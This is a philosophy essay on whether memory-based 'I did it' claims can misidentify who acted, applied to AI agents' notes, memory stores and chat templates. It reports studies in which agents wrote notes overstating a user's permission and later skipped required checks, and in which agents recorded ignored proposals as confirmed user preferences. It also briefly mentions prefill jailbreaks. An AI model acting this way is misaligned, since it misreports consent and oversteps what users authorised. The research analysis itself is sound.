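His second objection is that the challenge gives the rememberer new information. He compares it to a case in which someone believes the official report that President Kennedy's killer was an unconnected nobody, until a critic she trusts tells her, "The person who shot Kennedy was really a CIA agent." She still believes that exactly one person shot Kennedy, but now she also has the critic's word for it, because the critic assumes it in saying this. Similarly, anyone who tells Jane "You are not the person from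 whose past your memory impression derives" assumes that it derives from a single person's past. If Jane then concludes that this person saw lightning, her conclusion rests partly on what she has just heard.

Someone might reply that the challenge could leave open whether the impression comes from anybody's past at all. Morgan answers that the word "the" rules this out. This answer is weak, since the challenger could instead say, "That impression may not come from your past." Morgan's better argument does not depend on the wording. If Jane no longer knows that anyone saw lightning, she has not misidentified anyone. If she does know it, she must have learned it from something besides her memory. So Coliva may be right that memory claims depend on where an impression came from, but this dependence alone does not make them open to misidentification.

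### The skunk and the itch

James Pryor tests whether a person who gives up the belief "I was F" can still have evidence that "someone was F". He imagines a man who smells a skunk in his garden, sees an animal, and judges, "That is a skunk in my garden." The animal is something else, and the skunk is hiding behind it. If the man discovers his mistake, the smell still gives him good reason to think there is a skunk in the garden. Pryor argues that memory judgments can fail in the same way, as Jane's seems to. When she learns of the transplant, she loses her reason to think that she saw the lightning but keeps her reason to think that somebody did.

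The philosopher Aidan McGlynn adds the condition that the person's original evidence, and not only the news that undermines it, must support the weaker claim. If the surgeons tell Jane, "Some of your apparent memories are copies of Paul's," she can reasonably think that somebody saw the lightning. If they tell her only that the operation disturbed her memory and that some of her apparent memories are not of her own past, she can't tell whether her apparent memory of the lightning came from another person's past or is just a side effect. Only the first message supports the claim that somebody saw it, because it includes where the memories came from.

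If an AI agent learns that it did not write "I dropped the staging table", the line is still evidence about whoever did. This makes the agent more like the man who smells the skunk. So even someone who agrees with Evans about human memory can accept that the agent's claim to have dropped the table is open to misidentification.

Morgan had earlier defended memory with a different test. He argued that the man can know from the smell that there is a skunk even though "that is a skunk" is false, but that nobody can know from memory that someone was on a ship if "I was on a ship" is false. His argument relied on the principle that nobody gains knowledge by inferring it from a falsehood. McGlynn replied with an example from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 67 people in a room, infers that his 100 handouts will be enough, and seems to know this although there are 66. Morgan has some doubts about the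 example but no longer relies on the principle.

Morgan instead compares memory with introspection. A man mistakes an itch for a pain and judges "I am in pain", and another person's pain is causing the itch. (In a version by Joel Smith, the other person presses a button whenever she is in pain, and the button makes him itch.) The man is wrong, but someone is in pain, and that person's pain led to his judgment. Even so, Morgan takes it that the man has not misidentified anyone.

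Morgan then makes the two cases as alike as possible. Suppose the man mistakes an itch for a pain only when the other person is in pain, and he knows this about himself. His judgments are then a reliable sign that someone is in pain, so he has good reason to fall back on that claim. Someone could likewise know that his memory judgments are false only because of transplants. Morgan concludes that any notion of misidentification that applies to the memory case also applies to the itch, so memory is no less immune to it than introspection.

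But Morgan does not discuss how the two cases differ when the copy is exact. If the button gave the man an exact copy of the other person's pain, he would be in pain and his judgment would be true. Jane's claim to have seen the lightning would still be false even if she had an exact copy of Paul's memory. So the man is mistaken only if the copy is imperfect, and his mistake is about what he feels, whereas Jane need only be mistaken about who saw the lightning. Morgan could reply that he is comparing the evidence for the two judgments, not what makes them true. Even so, the difference gives a principled reason to see misidentification in Jane's case and not in the man's.

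### Who is the thinker?

Salje agrees with Evans that transplants do not refute the immunity of memory, but thinks Evans's explanation is only one of several. In her example, surgeons remove the parts of Earl's brain that store his memory of visiting the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona and graft them into Larry's brain. Larry, who has never been to Barcelona, wakes up with vivid impressions of sunlight coming through the church's high windows and judges, "I was in the Sagrada Familia."

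Salje accepts that the memory presents the visit in a first-person way, but she argues that this does not settle whom "I" refers to. According to a widely held rule, "I" in a thought refers to the thinker of that thought, and Larry's case shows that "the thinker" can mean at least three things. The *entertainer* is the person who can tell by introspection alone that he is having the thought. The *neural thinker* is the person whose brain physically sustains it. The *author* is the person whose mental history gave the thought its content. Salje draws on John Campbell's account of thought insertion, a delusion in which people believe that someone else has put thoughts in their minds. Campbell argues that these people do not contradict themselves, because a person can have a thought without having produced it.

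If "I" refers to the person entertaining the thought, it refers to Larry, and his judgment is false. Salje says that Larry has still not misidentified anyone, because his memory gave him reason to judge only that *he* had been there. This explanation comes from Evans.

If "I" refers to the author, it refers to Earl, and the judgment is true. Salje considers the possibility that Larry added some details, since people partly reconstruct their memories each time they recall them. But the claim that someone was in the Sagrada Familia depends entirely on Earl's visit.

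The answer for the neural thinker depends on who owns the grafted tissue. It might now be part of Larry's brain, because it works with the rest. It might still be Earl's, especially if he had only lent it. Or there might be no single answer, just as there may be none about whether a transplanted heart belongs to the donor or the recipient. In that case, "I" does not refer to a particular person. Salje argues that even then Larry can't have misidentified anyone, because misidentification requires "I" to refer to the wrong person.

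Her treatments of the first and last cases are hard to reconcile. She says that when "I" refers to Larry, his impressions support only a judgment about himself, but that when "I" has no single referent, the same impressions do seem to support the claim that someone was in the Sagrada Familia. How we assign a referent to "I" shouldn't change what the impressions are evidence for. If they support "someone was there" in both cases, then in the first case Larry is right that someone was there and wrong only in thinking it was him, which is misidentification.

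The author reading also assumes that the "I" in Larry's judgment refers to the same person as the "I" in his memory. But Larry is making the judgment himself, and it isn't obvious that an "I" he uses now should refer to Earl. The same problem arises with the staging table. In the notes, "I" refers to the agent that wrote the line. When another agent reads the line and tells a user "I dropped the staging table", it is using a new "I", and copying the words does not preserve what they referred to.

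Salje doubts that we need to choose one meaning of "the thinker". People learned to use "I" in cases where the entertainer, neural thinker and author were always the same person, so their usage may not settle the question for Larry.

### The self in the content of memory

In *Memory* (2019), Jordi Fernández defends the immunity of memory by appeal to what memories represent. He argues that the self is part of a memory's content because of what perception represents and how memory relates to it. Parfit's example of the running child suggests how this might work. Someone who sees a child approaching sees the child as coming towards her, and her later memory can preserve this. Fernández argues that the immunity is not refuted by quasi-memory or by observer memory, in which people remember a scene from a viewpoint outside their own bodies. Hamilton (2009), in *Memory and self-consciousness*,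 also defends the immunity and connects it with the idea that people think of themselves in a way they cannot think of anything else.

Parfit had already granted that Jane's memory might present her as the person who saw the lightning, but he argued that she could have such a memory without believing what it presents. So besides showing that the self is present in the memory, Fernández needs to show that once Jane stops believing she saw the lightning, the memory gives her no reason to think that anyone did.

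Kirk Michaelian rejects Fernández's conclusion, and his theory of memory also challenges Fernández's starting point. Vanbeveren-Lee (2025), in *Identity-Less Personal Past*, explains that on Michaelian's simulation theory, remembering is a kind of imagining. The more radical version does not require the person to have experienced the remembered event, or the event to have caused the memory. If a person constructs the scene when recalling it, the self in the scene need not come from an earlier perception and could be wrong even when the rest is accurate. Michaelian therefore needs another way to distinguish memory from imagination, and he appeals to the processes by which people judge where a mental image came from.

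Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, takes a middle position. He holds that a memory whose content refers to the rememberer is accurate only if the rememberer had the original experience. A memory without such a reference could in principle be transferred to someone else. On this view, Jane could receive an accurate memory of the lightning hitting the tower, but not of *herself* seeing it.

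Bernecker was answering Marya Schechtman, who thinks that part of a memory's content depends on its place in a person's wider psychology. She also doubts that the operation would be possible. If the brain stores each memory across many connections and uses the same connections for many memories, surgeons may be unable to take out just a few memories. Parfit knew that a memory trace probably involves many cells, and he supposed that surgeons had found a way to copy one. That supposition may show that quasi-memory makes sense, but it doesn't show that a human brain could receive a quasi-memory.

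### Disputed memories and patient R.B.

In 2001 Mercedes Sheen, Simon Kemp and David Rubin described twins who each claimed the same memory as their own. Such a dispute doesn't by itself show which twin is wrong, or even that only one of them had the experience, since similar things can happen to both. A clearer case of misidentification without surgery would be two sisters who both seem to remember winning a school race, when a reliable record shows that only one of them, Nora, ran. Her sister Elsa is right that someone won, but she mistakes the winner for herself.

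Whether Elsa's mistake counts against the immunity of memory depends on how she came to make it. She may have watched Nora win and later begun to picture the race from the runner's point of view. Or she may have heard the story many times and imagined it so vividly that she now takes the image for a memory. In either case, she lacks a quasi-memory of Nora's running in Shoemaker's sense, because no process like memory connects Nora's experience to Elsa's present state. Shoemaker and Fernández claim immunity only for judgments based on full and accurate memories, and Elsa's memory is not accurate.

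But people can't always tell an accurate memory from an inaccurate one. If Elsa's only grounds are that she seems to remember running, then people in the actual world can misattribute actions on the same grounds, and apparent memory lacks even de facto immunity. A defender of Evans would ask whether Elsa's apparent memory, without the family's stories, gives her any reason to think that someone won the race. If it doesn't, she is under an illusion about her own past, and she knows from the stories that someone won.

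Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, studied R.B. mainly through his own reports. R.B. was an engineer with a master's degree in physics. In 2002 a car hit him while he was cycling, leaving him with mild language difficulties and amnesia for the days around the accident. About two months after leaving hospital, once he was off pain medication, he reported that the loss of ownership affected all his memories from before the injury. He could recall scenes at will, such as a childhood day at the beach with his family and an evening studying with friends at MIT, and other people confirmed the events he described. But he said that recalling the beach was like looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday.

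His memories of events after the injury felt normal. His sense of owning the older memories returned gradually and in no order he could detect, so he might own one memory but not another connected to it. After about eight months, he seemed to own them all.

Klein and Nichols infer that one part of the memory system supplies the scene and another adds the sense that it happened to oneself. They use the case against Schechtman, who argues that a memory's content cannot be separated from its being one's own, so any supposed quasi-memory must either be a delusion or presuppose identity. R.B.'s memories were accurate, so they were not delusions. To show that they did not presuppose identity either, Klein and Nichols argue that it is an open question whether R.B. was the same person as the child on the beach. But R.B. himself said he had never intellectually doubted that these scenes were part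 of his life.

Bernecker thinks the case casts doubt on Schechtman's view but does not prove that memory is a kind of quasi-memory. Schechtman accepts that some memories might be independent of identity, but not the autobiographical ones that theories of personal identity rely on. Bernecker replies that R.B.'s memories were autobiographical. The evidence is limited because it comes from one man trying to describe an unusual feeling.

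R.B. still judged, correctly, that he had been at MIT, but he seems to have reached this judgment in an unusual way. He suggested that he accepted the scenes as his own because they fitted a continuous pattern leading up to the present. Someone who relies on that kind of inference can make the mistake Shoemaker describes. If surgeons had given R.B. a classmate's memory of the same study lounge, it might have fitted the pattern just as well. He could then have been right that someone had studied there that evening but wrong to conclude that it was him.

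## An agent that reads back its own notes

R.B. lost the feeling that his memories were his own, but he could still recall the scenes. An AI agent that begins every session with an empty context has nothing to recall until it reads notes from an earlier session. In the simplest arrangement, one agent has one private store and writes every line in it, so the claim "I did this" ought to be safest here.

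### From the event to the claim

Suppose the database agent issues a command on Monday at 14:02 to drop the staging table, and the database replies that the command succeeded. The context now contains the command as the model's own output and the reply as a tool result. Before the session closes, the agent adds the line "Dropped the staging table, 14:02" to its notes file, which the application saves. On Tuesday, the application copies the file into the context of a new session. The user asks where the table went, and the agent answers, "I dropped it."

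On Monday the agent had direct evidence for all of this. By Tuesday one line has replaced the command and the reply in its context. The line has no grammatical subject because on Monday it was obvious who had acted.

A summary can also misreport what happened. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93 per cent of 599 notes were rated broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

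The researchers then gave the notes to new sessions that faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in 35 to 81 per cent of episodes, compared with under 1 per cent when they had no notes. They also skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of episodes when given the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note, so some of the failures came from how the models applied what they read. The agents misjudged what the instruction covered but did not misattribute it. Their errors still show how much an agent can alter a record that only it writes to.

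### Memory or a diary?

Shoemaker's rule against inference from diaries may exclude the agent's notes. Suppose a woman finds "Took the cat to the vet" in her diary and doesn't remember the visit. She concludes that she went, because the diary is hers and she doesn't write false entries in it. The agent seems to be in the same position on Tuesday.

An even closer match comes from a 1966 paper by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, which gave the causal theory of memory its standard form. In their example, Kent has lost his memory of an accident and can describe it only because Gray, whom he once told about it, has told him the story back. Kent's experience therefore helped cause his description, but he doesn't remember the accident.

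To explain why, Martin and Deutscher set three conditions for remembering, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote and discuss in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. The person must represent the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. If it was a public event, the person must have observed it. And the past experience must have produced a state or series of states in the person, which in turn produced the representation. They also require these states to be a structural analogue of what the person experienced, and they limit how much a prompt may supply. Kent doesn't meet these conditions because his account comes from Gray's prompting and not from anything the accident left in him.

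With the notes file in Gray's place, the agent looks like Kent. The file returns exactly the words that went into it, while Gray might misremember, but another of Martin and Deutscher's examples suggests that accurate copying is not enough for remembering. A student burns chemistry formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during the exam. The marks are accurate and never leave his body, yet he doesn't remember what was in the textbook. He can give back only what he inscribed. Similarly, if the user asks the agent why it dropped the table, the agent can suggest a likely reason, but it can't learn from the one-line note what its reason was on Monday.

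Martin and Deutscher thought, however, that memory could lie outside the body. They imagined creatures that receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they simply remember, as people do, without asking it questions about the past. Sutton and Windhorst compare them with Otto, the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a man with early Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. Clark argues that if Otto uses the notebook automatically, without first consulting it and then interpreting what he finds, it does the job of memory. Someone might steal the notebook or tamper with it, but brains also suffer damage.

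Some agents fit Clark's description better than others. An agent that calls a tool to open a file is consulting it. If the application loads the notes before the model produces anything, the agent doesn't have to look them up, but it still has to work out what "dropped" means here and whose action the line describes.

A better argument for Clark's side is that a language model accesses its recent past in much the same way. A minute after deleting something, in the same session, the model can report the deletion only because the command is still in its context. If depending on text rules out remembering, the agent doesn't remember even its previous step.

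During Monday's session, however, the key-value cache can still hold the internal states the model computed as it issued the command and processed the reply. If the application restored the complete transcript on Tuesday, the same model would compute practically the same states again. Reading the one-line summary "Dropped the staging table, 14:02" produces different states. A restored transcript can therefore reasonably be called a structural analogue of what happened, and the agent can search it for further details, whereas the summary is much more like a diary entry.

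This conclusion depends on the causal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on how people construct their memories has intensified the debate over whether that theory is viable. Sutton and Windhorst themselves doubt that the "limits of accuracy" can be clearly set if remembering always involves some rebuilding. Human memories also differ less from an agent's summaries if people rebuild much of what they remember.

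### What each view implies for immunity

If an agent's notes work like a diary, its claim "I dropped the table" depends on two beliefs. The first is that whoever the entry describes dropped the table, and the second is that the entry describes this agent. The second can be false when the first is true, so the claim is open to misidentification.

On Clark's view, the agent need not reason from any belief about whose notes they are, just as the creatures don't ask whose box they are wearing. At most, it presupposes in the background that the notes are its own. But suppose the factory mixes up two boxes, and a creature seems to remember its neighbour's morning. Shoemaker would call this a quasi-memory, and the creature could be right about what happened but wrong about who did it. Evans, who held that apparent memories present the past as one's own, would call it an illusion.

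The dispute about the boxes matters less when the record is a sentence that anyone can read. Even if the agent learns that the file came from another customer's system, the line is still evidence that somebody dropped the table. So on either view, a private store gives only de facto immunity, and only while every action it describes is the agent's own.

### Does a machine have the right kind of past state?

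Shoemaker requires a quasi-memory to correspond to a "past cognitive and sensory state" of the event. We don't know whether language models have such states in the sense that people do, but we can read the requirement functionally, to mean that the system must have been in a state that depended on the event and guided what it did and reported afterward. The model's internal states on Monday meet this description, because the agent would have reported something else if the database had rejected the command.

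Shoemaker's account of the cognitive part is undemanding. He rejects the view that remembering consists in having a mental image or some other inner representation. The sensory part is harder to satisfy, since the agent's nearest equivalent to a sensory state is the text of a tool result. Anyone who thinks a sensory state must be felt will deny that any agent's notes are quasi-memories. Even so, the agent's claims could be open to misidentification, because that error is defined without reference to experience.

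On the functional reading, summaries also lose the difference between doing something and learning about it. Shoemaker points out that when people forget how they came to know about an event, their vaguer memory matches a wider range of past states. The summary "Staging table dropped" is vague in this way, since it fits an agent that ran the command, one that watched a colleague run it, or one that read about it in an email.

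### Whose decision went into the store?

Only the agent can write to a private store, but its notes can still include information from others, because its context also contains the user's messages, web pages and documents. Suppose the user mentions having dropped the staging table that morning, and the agent notes, "Staging table dropped this morning." In a later session, the agent might read this and claim to have dropped the table itself. Signing the note would not prevent this mistake, because a signature shows only who wrote the note, and the agent did write it.

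An agent can also make the opposite mistake and record its own idea as the user's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in personal assistants in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one scenario, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities. The user doesn't respond and instead asks when their passport expires. LangMem, a memory system that extracts notes from conversations, stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and gave as an example a choice the user had never made. When the user later wanted another audiobook, agents built on four different models all followed the supposed preference without asking, and one told the user it was acting "per your preference".

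The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and made five versions of each, for a total of 800 tests. In four versions, the assistant makes a proposal, and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it only for certain situations, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The researchers placed the scenarios in simulated histories of 18 sessions, spread over two to five months, and ended each version with the same request. The agent should act directly if the user had accepted the proposal and ask first if the user had ignored it.

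The study tested four memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, MemOS and LangMem) with four models. Its main measure pairs the accepted and ignored versions of each scenario. An agent scores only if it acts in the accepted version and asks in the ignored one, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. No combination of memory system and model got more than 23 per cent of the pairs right. Models given the complete conversation history instead got between 3 and 14 per cent.

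Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and examined what each had stored. The last column is the share of ignored proposals that an agent kept, multiplied by the share of those kept proposals that it recorded as confirmed.

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals kept | Of those, recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user | Share of all ignored proposals |
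|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% | 29% |

When these agents kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they almost always recorded it as having the user's authority, but in all but one case they didn't keep most of these proposals. A language model, DeepSeek-Flash, classified both the agents' behaviour and the stored records. The researchers found that its judgments of the behaviour agreed closely with another model's, but they don't report the same check for the records. OpenJarvis's memory feature is off by default, and the researchers turned it on for the test.

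These figures combine two errors. The agent made the audiobook suggestion, so crediting it to the user is misattribution. But if the store records that the user *agreed*, it records an event that never happened. The category "confirmed or facts about the user" covers both errors. In either case, an agent that says in a later session "I did this because you asked me to" may be right that it acted but wrong about whose decision it was.

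How often this happens depends heavily on the memory system. A smaller test used 40 of the scenarios to examine what three systems retained after the user ignored a proposal. LangMem had turned 77 per cent of these memories into general user preferences, compared with 10 per cent for Mem0 and 2 per cent for MemOS. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the scenarios. In a sample of 395 proposals that chatbots made to real users, 7 per cent received an explicit yes and 24 per cent received no response. In 41 per cent, the user went along with the proposal without saying so, and it is hard to tell whether they accepted it for anything beyond the immediate task.

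Better storage alone would not solve the problem. When models had the complete history, 71 per cent of their errors occurred even though evidence of whether the user had agreed could be recovered from the text. Adding only the content of the proposals to the memory made agents more likely to act on ones the user had ignored. Recording whether the user had accepted them raised DeepSeek-Flash from 7 to 41 per cent of pairs correct and Qwen3.8-Flash from 9 to 34 per cent, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero.

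As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a separate ledger. For each arrangement, it records who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which part of the dialogue supports this. Before an agent takes a consequential action, fixed rules check it against the ledger, and a further check consults the original conversation. With LangMem, this reduced the rate at which agents acted without permission from 30 to 9 per cent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44 to 8 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents still got about half or more of the accepted-and-ignored pairs wrong. The ledger directly addresses misattribution at the writing stage, because it records whose idea something was as well as who wrote it down. But a model has to fill in the ledger, and it can misattribute ideas there too.

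### Claiming a past that is not in the record

An agent can also claim experiences that its store doesn't contain. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes testing for this with pairs of invented characters who share a public profile but have different pasts. In the paper's example, both characters are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana named Mara. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other spent three years in Kyoto. The tester asks the first Mara where she found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. The model playing her may know a lot about Kyoto's tea shops, but it should answer as Mara that she never lived in Japan. The paper calls this "appropriate ignorance".

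An agent that has only the shared profile cannot do well on such questions, because its chance of giving any particular answer is the same whichever Mara it is supposed to be. If no answer is right for both Maras, its chances of being right for each add up to at most 100 per cent, so on average it is right at most half the time.

He and Yu plan a test of 10,000 questions but have so far published only a pilot, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with two pairs of characters and 22 questions. On the ten questions designed to tell the paired lives apart, neither model gave a valid answer for its assigned life when it had only the profile. Both scored between 87.5 and 100 per cent when they had the character's history in some form. Neither model gave answers that fitted the other life, except that Claude Opus 5 did so 8.3 per cent of the time when it had a profile without further instructions.

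Most of the profile-only answers fitted neither life, but that category includes "I don't know" answers, so the pilot provides no usable rate of invented memories. Software interpreted the answers by looking for keywords and patterns, and nobody has yet carried out the planned human check. An earlier version of the software mistook denials for claims to remember.

If the first Mara describes her favourite tea shop in Kyoto, the error is fabrication, even if the second Mara went to that shop. He and Yu keep each character's history out of the other's materials, so the answer may match the second Mara's life but can't come from it. This difference matters on Shoemaker's causal version of quasi-memory but not on his weak version, which requires only a match with somebody's past. The error would be misattribution only if someone else's real experience had reached the agent, as when a user describes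 living in Kyoto and the agent later claims to have lived there.

He and Yu's test also includes questions in which the user insists on a false story about the agent's past, repeats it, or says that the two of them have already discussed it. The pilot has only two such questions, too few to show how well the models resist. But He and Yu's rule for storing these claims is useful. The system should record that the user *said* something happened, and record that it happened only if it has separate grounds. Under this rule, the database agent would write "User reports dropping the staging table this morning", and a later session would have no reason to say that the agent dropped it.

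They also allow an agent to conclude that an event didn't happen from its absence in the record only where the record is supposed to be complete. If software automatically logs every command the database agent issues, and the log contains no command to drop the table, the agent has good reason to say "I didn't drop it". If the agent chooses what to write down, it can conclude very little from the absence of a note.

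## A transcript in which other text stands in the agent's own turns

An agent doesn't need notes about what it did earlier in the same conversation, because its messages are still in its context. But if an application puts someone else's text under the agent's label, the agent may claim that text's words, decisions and commands as its own.

### How a chat template assigns roles

An application usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system (for the developer's instructions), user or assistant. Before each request, a formatting program called a chat template turns the list into one text. In the templates for Alibaba's Qwen models, each message begins with a special marker and the name of its role, and ends with another marker. After the last message, the template adds the opening of a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. The application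 then adds the answer to the list and sends the whole list again with the next request.

Some templates also format the assistant's earlier messages differently from the rest. The template for Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, puts an empty reasoning section in front of them. But a template formats whatever the application has stored under the assistant role as the assistant's, without checking who wrote it.

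Text that a model did not generate can end up in its assistant messages in several ways. A developer may supply the first words of an answer, called a prefill, so that the model continues in a particular format. Users also write prefills to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, as Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Safety researchers insert or rewrite whole assistant messages to see how a model will continue. One model may also take over a conversation that another began. Suppose the company that runs the database agent switches to a newer model on Monday night and gives it the complete transcript. The new model then finds Monday's command to drop the staging table in an assistant message, where one of its own commands would be.

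A developer could also invent both the command and the database's reply. An agent that then said "I dropped the table" would be reporting something that never happened. In the case where the model changed, the table was deleted, and the only doubt is about who deleted it.

### The same message in three roles

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the role label. They prepared 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of the entries on a ledger page, with no "I" or "you" in them. Using each model's own template, they placed each text in turn in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In the main test, this message opened the conversation. The text and the question after it stayed the same, so any difference in the model's response came from the role and its formatting.

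They tested 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from 14 developers. To look for an internal mark of the model's own role, they recorded the model's states at every layer and measured the distance *D* between the three versions of each text. They then calculated a ratio for the assistant role:

*R* = *D*(user, system) ÷ the average of *D*(assistant, user) and *D*(assistant, system)

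A small *R* means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, *R* was 0.26, so the distance between the user and system versions was about a quarter of their average distance from the assistant version. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as having the mark if the assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three in at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts set aside for testing. A model had the mark, which they call a self-index, if any layer beyond the first third of its depth met this standard, either on the message itself or at the point where the model begins its reply.

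Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, which affected their next-token predictions even when nobody asked about authorship. In theory, when differences are small, the gap between two sets of predictions grows with the square of the distance between the states behind them. The assistant version's predictions should therefore differ from the others about 1/*R*² times as much as the user and system versions' predictions differ from each other. Ranking the models by the predicted and measured ratios gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). The fitted exponent was 1.57 rather than the expected 2, though its margin of error just includes 2.

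The mark also lasted through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99 per cent of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50 per cent. When the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, the resulting difference kept 39 per cent.

To test recognition, they asked each model whether the model itself, the user or the system had written the message. A model passed if it answered "you (the AI assistant)" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed. The table gives their results in the mode with reasoning. For MiMo, the researchers counted the default mode as this mode, although it produces no written reasoning.

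| Model | Assistant messages claimed | User or system messages claimed (higher of the two) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

The standard was low enough for EXAONE to pass while claiming about one assistant message in six. Moonlight-16B-A3B claimed 66 per cent of assistant messages but failed because it also claimed up to 59 per cent of the others.

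All seven models that passed the recognition test had a self-index. Six more had a self-index but failed the test, and the other twelve had no self-index and also failed. If having a self-index were unrelated to recognition, the probability that all seven passing models would be among the thirteen with a self-index is C(13,7)/C(25,7), or about 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two Qwen3.8 models and two gpt-oss models, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

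### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues got better evidence by editing the mark in six models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They removed the mark from an assistant message by replacing its values along those directions with the values from the same text as a user message, and added the mark to a user message by doing the reverse.

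After removal, no model claimed more than 7 per cent of assistant messages. The effect of installation varied much more between models. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B normally claimed 4 per cent of user messages, but roughly half after installation. In GLM-5.3-Flash, installation closed only 9 per cent of the gap between user and assistant messages. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of claiming by at most 15 percentage points. The edits did not seem to damage the models in general, because they still correctly answered at least 93 per cent of questions about a number in the message or an unrelated multiplication.

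The researchers also used a guessing game that never asks who wrote a message. In one message, the writer announces that they have chosen a secret number. If it is an assistant message, the model should ask the user to guess, and if it is a user message, the model should guess. Five of the seven combinations of model and mode could play properly under at least one version of the instructions. Removing the mark from gpt-oss-120b made it abandon the role of number-setter in all 100 games. Removal did not change how Qwen3.8-27B played without reasoning, even though it had stopped the same model from claiming its messages when asked, so that model must have another way of tracking its role in the game.

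Formatting also affects whether a model claims a message as its own. The templates of all seven models in the table add something besides the role name to the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers left out Qwen3.8-27B's empty reasoning section, the model's rate of claiming assistant messages without reasoning fell from 79 to 10 per cent. With reasoning, it still claimed 63 per cent. Hiding the corresponding tokens from the gpt-oss models had a smaller effect. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds no extra formatting, recognised assistant messages when they came as answers to a user's request, so such formatting isn't always necessary.

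All these tests counted an answer as correct if it matched the role that the conversation assigned to a message, regardless of who had written it. The researchers had prepared the texts in advance, so the models had not written the messages they claimed. When gpt-oss-120b claimed 97 per cent of the assistant messages, each claim matched the assigned role but was wrong about authorship. Li and colleagues say they measured the assigned source because that is what a model in ordinary use has to work with. A model could therefore score well on their measure of "recognition" without ever noticing that someone else had filled the assistant's turns.

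### Supplied answers

In 2025, Lindsey tested whether a model can notice text in its own turn that it did not write. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer for them with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

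Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal states while it read the sentence. The pattern came from recordings of those states when the model was about to talk about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident, and in some cases it made up a reason for having chosen it. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Patterns for unrelated words had a smaller effect, and adding the matching pattern only after the supplied answer did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier states, which normally reflect what it was about to say. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable, and they were strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test.

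However, a model that says "that was an accident" has correctly denied intending the word, but it hasn't denied writing it. It may still be attributing the word to itself, just as someone who apologises for a slip of the tongue still admits to having said it.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and told it to report afterwards whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually detected this prefill. They then replaced the key-value cache entries for the user's request with entries from a request to describe haggis. After this change, the model usually treated the answer as its own. Across five subject areas, the probability that it would report a prefill fell from between 56 and 99 per cent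 to below 1 per cent in four areas and 16 per cent in the fifth.

The researchers could also make the model disown an answer it had written freely, by replacing the cached request with one that didn't match the answer. Both edits worked even when made after the answer was complete. The model must therefore compare the answer with its stored plan when it has to judge who wrote it, rather than recording the author as it writes. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) notes that the cache itself could not identify the author, since it records where the model read each token but not who wrote it.

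This comparison can catch an answer that the model would not have planned. It would probably miss a supplied answer that happened to fit, or one written by another instance of the same model, because that instance would form much the same plan from the same request.

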